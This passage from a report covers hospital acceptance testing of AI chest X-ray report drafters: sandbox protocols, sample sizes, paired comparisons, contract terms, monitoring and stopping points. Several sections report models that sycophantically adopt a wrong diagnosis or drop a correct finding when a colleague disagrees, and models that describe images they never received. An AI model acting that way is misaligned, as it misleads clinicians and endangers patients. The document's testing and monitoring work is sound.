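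The tests in the second and third rows are best used together. *Consistent but Dangerous* found models that were consistent because they relied on the text, so a tender that covers only consistency could favour the worst product. A manufacturer that has prepared for the ten elements in FDA's discussion paper may already have many of these results, but probably not those from the image swaps.

Few vendors are likely to have a complete set of answers yet, so a hospital that rejected every incomplete bid might have nobody left to buy from. It could instead ask the vendor for a test environment and run the missing tests itself. This environment is essential for a report drafter whose prompt the vendor has fixed, because the hospital must be able to change the referral note, the earlier reports and the image separately, which the ordinary user screen may not allow.

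### The local acceptance test

The American College of Radiology (2025) told FDA, in comments on monitoring AI devices, that some institutions introduce a new model over three to six months. They first run it on cases with known answers in a sandbox, a test system separate from patient care. If it performs as expected, they try it on a limited number of current patients. They release it to all users only if both the results and the users' experience are good.

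The sandbox is the place for behavioural tests. For a chest X-ray drafter, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Select recent X-rays that the vendor has never received, with only one per patient. Include portable X-rays and every type of scanner in use, and add extra cases of urgent findings.
2. Have two radiologists read each X-ray without the draft, and a third settle any disagreement.
3. Decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable, before anyone sees the model's output.
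4. Draft each report twice from identical inputs.
5. Change one input at a time. Reword the referral note, swap in an X-ray with the same finding and then one with the opposite finding, and put a wrong diagnosis and then a right one in the note in the same words.
6. Have a radiologist review every case in which a finding appeared or disappeared, and sort the changes into justified and unjustified ones.

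This makes seven drafts per case, or 2,800 for 400 X-rays. If the first two radiologists each need three minutes per X-ray, labelling takes about 40 hours. If 600 drafts change and each takes two minutes to review, the review adds 20 hours. The behavioural tests therefore take less time than the labelling, and a hospital that has labelled its cases for an accuracy test should run them as well. A hospital that can't label its cases can still run the tests with repeats and reworded notes, which need no answer key.

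Hospitals have to keep their test cases secret. According to the College, some vendors have agreements to use a site's images and final reports to train later versions of their models. A hospital with such an agreement should exclude its test cases from the training data, or the next version may have memorised them.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the hospital expects that about 10 per cent of drafts will change when the referral note is reworded, and wants to know the true rate to within 3 percentage points. With *p* for the expected rate and *d* for the margin, the number of cases for 95 per cent confidence is:

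- n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² = 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385

With 100 cases, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the hospital could hardly tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent.

The hospital hopes to see no dangerous failures, but even a test with none in 300 cases allows a true rate as high as about 1 per cent, as in the earlier example of a manufacturer's test. (With no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.) At a hospital with 20,000 relevant X-rays a year, 1 per cent would mean 200 failures. If the failure being tested is losing a pneumothorax that the model had correctly reported, all 300 X-rays have to show a pneumothorax. If one X-ray in 50 does, the hospital would have to go through about 15,000 consecutive X-rays to find 300.

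Rewording the note five times for each of 60 X-rays does not add 300 independent cases toward these numbers, because if the first rewording changes the draft for a difficult X-ray, the others probably will too. Several X-rays of one patient are not independent cases either.

In SAIL Lab's data, GPT-5-mini flipped on 211 of 1,887 paraphrases of 497 Boston questions. If every paraphrase were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the flip rate would run from 9.8 to 12.7 per cent. When SAIL Lab allowed for the similarity between paraphrases of the same question, the interval widened to between 9.1 and 13.3 per cent. The 1,887 paraphrases therefore gave about as much precision as 870 independent results.

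Statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which similar results increase the number needed:

- Design effect = 1 + (results per case − 1) × correlation between results for the same case

The two intervals imply a design effect of about 2.2 and a correlation of about 0.42. With five paraphrases per case, the design effect would be 2.7, so the five would count as a little under two independent cases. Extra paraphrases help, but much less than extra patients. The correlation could be higher for another product, so the safe plan is to use 385 different patients.

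### Comparing two products

Suppose two products, A and B, draft reports for the same 400 X-rays, and a product fails on an X-ray if rewording the referral note removes a correct finding from its report.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 330 | 14 |
| A fails | 30 | 26 |

A failed 56 cases (14 per cent) and B failed 40 (10 per cent). The 330 cases that both passed and the 26 that both failed don't help to decide between them. Only one product failed in each of the other 44 cases, A in 30 and B in 14. If the products were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed, like the toss of a coin. The paired test, *McNemar's test*, calculates how often 44 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14. This would happen about 2.3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

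If the hospital had treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 400 patients, the probability would have been about 8 per cent, and it might have concluded that the evidence was too weak. Using the same X-rays for both products stops differences in difficulty between patients from affecting the comparison. It costs nothing extra, and neither vendor can object that its rival got easier cases.

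A hospital needs more than the paired test to decide which product to buy. B's advantage is 4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2, so the real benefit may be small. The kind of failure also matters, and a hospital may reasonably prefer A if A's 30 failures mostly concern old rib fractures and B's 14 include several pneumothoraces. The hospital should also choose its main comparison in advance, because comparing two equally good products on ten independent measures gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

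### Contract terms

An acceptance test applies only to the version the hospital tested. The College advises sites to reassess a model after each update and record the version in their monitoring database. A hospital can do this only if the vendor tells it about updates, so the contract should cover at least four points.

- The vendor supplies a fixed version. "Version" should include the foundation model, the system prompt and settings such as temperature, since a change to any of them can alter the drafts.
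- The vendor gives notice of every update, long enough in advance for the hospital to test it. Where the vendor depends on another company's foundation model, it should have to pass on that company's notices too.
- The hospital may retest at any time, and may refuse an update or go back to the previous version if the new one fails.
- The hospital has access to logs that record the inputs, the version, the draft and the signed report for each case. Without them, nobody can work out later why a finding disappeared.

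Price can keep a hospital from using its right to retest. In a letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology (2026) said that vendors charge for many AI tools per patient or per use. Under such pricing, the 2,800 drafts in the example would cost as much as using the tool on 2,800 patients. The contract should exempt test runs from the charge.

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. An old version may contain a fault that the update corrects, and supporting a different version for each hospital is expensive. As a compromise, the hospital can let the vendor install urgent safety fixes at once, provided that the hospital can rerun its tests immediately afterwards and suspend the product without penalty if it fails them.

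Contract terms matter even more for software that FDA doesn't regulate, such as a tool that only shortens a radiologist's dictated findings. The College's letter says that no established standards set out who is responsible for updating these tools' models, logging and responding to incidents. If the contract doesn't assign these responsibilities, the hospital may not find out that nobody kept logs until after a mistake.

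### Silent running before launch

Once a product has passed in the sandbox, the hospital can run it silently on new patients. This is stricter than the College's second phase, in which clinicians may already use the model. Silent running can expose faults in the connections between systems. The College lists several, including failed routing of images, exam codes that send a study to the wrong model, and results that arrive too late. If a routing fault keeps the image from reaching a VLM, the model may still produce a plausible draft from the text alone, because many models describe images they never received.

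The hospital should compare the silent drafts with the signed reports and have a radiologist examine the disagreements. It should also examine a random sample of cases in which the two agree, since the model and the original radiologist can miss the same finding. At 150 chest X-rays a day, four weeks would produce 4,200 drafts. That is enough to find a routing fault that affects one case in 500, but too few to estimate the rate of rare medical errors precisely.

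### Monitoring and stopping points

After launch, signed reports become a less reliable standard for judging a model that drafts them. The College treats the radiologist's final report as the main reference standard, and its Assess-AI registry tracks how well a model's output agrees with it. This works for software that flags a finding and leaves the report to the radiologist, but a drafting product writes the first version of the report. If radiologists signed every draft unread, agreement would be perfect. The College warns that fatigue and automation bias affect both agreement and the rate at which users override the model.

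A hospital can get an independent comparison by randomly withholding the draft for a small share of X-rays. Suppose it withholds drafts for 1,000 of its 20,000 X-rays in a year, and radiologists report fluid around the lung in 15 per cent of those but only 12 per cent of the rest. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the drafts are probably leading radiologists to miss some fluid (or, less likely, to stop reporting fluid that isn't there). The method is too weak for rare findings, so the hospital has to rely on second readings and later scans for those.

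Hospitals should set written stopping points before launch, because a department that has come to depend on a product will find reasons to continue. Suppose that, in the first months, later scans or second readings reveal an average of three missed urgent findings a month in reports that began as drafts. The hospital could decide to suspend the product if a month's count reaches eight. If the true rate stayed at three, chance alone would produce a count that high about once every seven years. If the true rate tripled to nine, the hospital would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching eight in the first month. A stopping point of six would raise that chance to 88 per cent but cause a false alarm about once a year, which seems acceptable when the missed findings are urgent.

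After an update, the hospital can compare the old and new versions using the same paired test it would use for two rival products. If 12 of 400 cases newly fail and 2 newly pass, the hospital should refuse the update, even though 10 additional failures may look minor. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally reliable.

The College lists other reasons for a new assessment, such as new scanners or imaging protocols, changes in the patient population, and results that stop arriving. If performance drops, it recommends notifying the vendor, investigating the cause with a targeted audit and, where patients are at risk, returning to an earlier version or suspending access. It also asks for a further period of evaluation before full use resumes. Hospitals would need a way to write reports without AI drafts during that time.

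### What official and professional bodies advise

The American College of Radiology has turned much of this advice into a professional standard. In May 2026 its council approved the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It covers governance, product selection, local acceptance testing and monitoring, and it includes software that FDA doesn't regulate. The College also recognises departments that follow good practice through a programme called ARCH-AI. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, sites *attest* that they have arrangements such as acceptance testing in place, so recognition is weak evidence that a department has tested a product well. A formal accreditation programme is in preparation, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the College's council is expected to approve it in spring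 2027.

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, works with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group. Their joint guidance of September 2025 calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, according to 24x7, a magazine for managers of medical equipment. The guidance isn't binding. In 2026 CHAI released detailed governance playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, as described in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification assesses the organisation rather than individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so a certified hospital may govern AI well and still have a report-drafting model that ignores the X-ray.

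In England, NHS buyers use NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. Under a separate standard, DCB0160, the organisation that introduces a health IT system is responsible for identifying the system's hazards and recording how they are controlled. Both predate generative report drafters, and buyers should check for newer versions. Neither sets a test for consistency or sycophancy, but an NHS trust could enter "draft repeats an old finding" or "draft adopts a wrong diagnosis from the referral" in the hazard log and cite its own test results as evidence.

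The American Hospital Association, which represents the buyers, is more worried about the burden of monitoring. According to 24x7, it urged the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices. It also warned that small hospitals, rural hospitals and those that treat many patients who can't pay may lack the staff and technical resources to oversee complex AI. It suggested training, technical assistance and possibly public funding.

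Little of this advice deals directly with the behaviours in question, so a hospital could follow all of it and never discover that its product abandons a correct finding when a colleague disagrees. The College's 2025 comments to FDA mention neither sycophancy nor rewording tests. In its 2026 letter, the College asks for "stress/robustness testing" before deployment, which could include rewording and image swaps, but it doesn't specify them. The hospital association names bias, hallucinations and drift. It also asks FDA to capture "algorithmic instability" in reports of adverse events, which is the closest any of these bodies comes to addressing consistency. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, list the guidance's themes as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment.

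The profession is aware that generated text raises new problems. In June 2026 Christoph Wald, who chairs the American College of Radiology's Board of Chancellors, gave a talk in London called "When the model speaks in sentences". The College describes the talk as presenting its framework for deploying and monitoring such models. The simplest improvement would be to add repeats, image swaps and paired true and false corrections to the existing advice on acceptance testing, since hospitals already expect to do some work at that stage.

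### Shared testing centres

If 50 hospitals each spent 60 hours testing the same product, the total would be 3,000 hours. A shared centre could spend 400 hours on a much more thorough test, and each hospital could spend 10 on a local check, for a total of 900. The centre could also collect 300 cases of a rare finding, which a small hospital might not see in years, and employ people who know how to write fair paraphrases. A vendor is more likely to give a test environment to one centre than to 50 hospitals.

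Parts of such a system already exist. The College is a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which several institutions evaluate generative AI together. The College's Assess-AI registry compares a site's results with national figures. The registry uses software that processes patient data at the hospital and sends only limited, de-identified data to the College. In December 2025, 2,321 facilities were using that software for various programmes. A centre could use a similar arrangement to send a test to hospitals and collect the scores without collecting the X-rays.

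The main argument against relying on a centre is that results vary with the cases. In SAIL Lab's main table, RadFM's flip rate is 13.7 per cent on X-rays from the United States, 32.8 per cent on X-rays from Spain and 54.7 per cent on X-rays from Vietnam. Some of that variation must come from differences in the questions, but a hospital can't know in advance which collection its own cases resemble. A centre also can't test the connection to a hospital's own systems or the way its doctors write referral notes. And if every hospital relies on one test set, a leak misleads all of them.

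Some faults carry over from one image collection to another. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their image swaps with X-rays from Stanford, the models that had ignored the images in the first collection did so again. A centre can therefore rule out products that have gross faults in grounding or cannot tell true corrections from false ones, and publish the results so that hospitals don't waste time on those products.

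The remaining local test can be small. If a product makes no failures on 60 of a hospital's own cases, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. A test of this size isn't precise enough to choose between two good products, but it would reveal a product that works at the centre and fails badly on local X-rays. Large academic hospitals have the resources to run the full test, and small hospitals would benefit if the large ones shared their results. Vendors' contracts should therefore not forbid hospitals to publish what they find.
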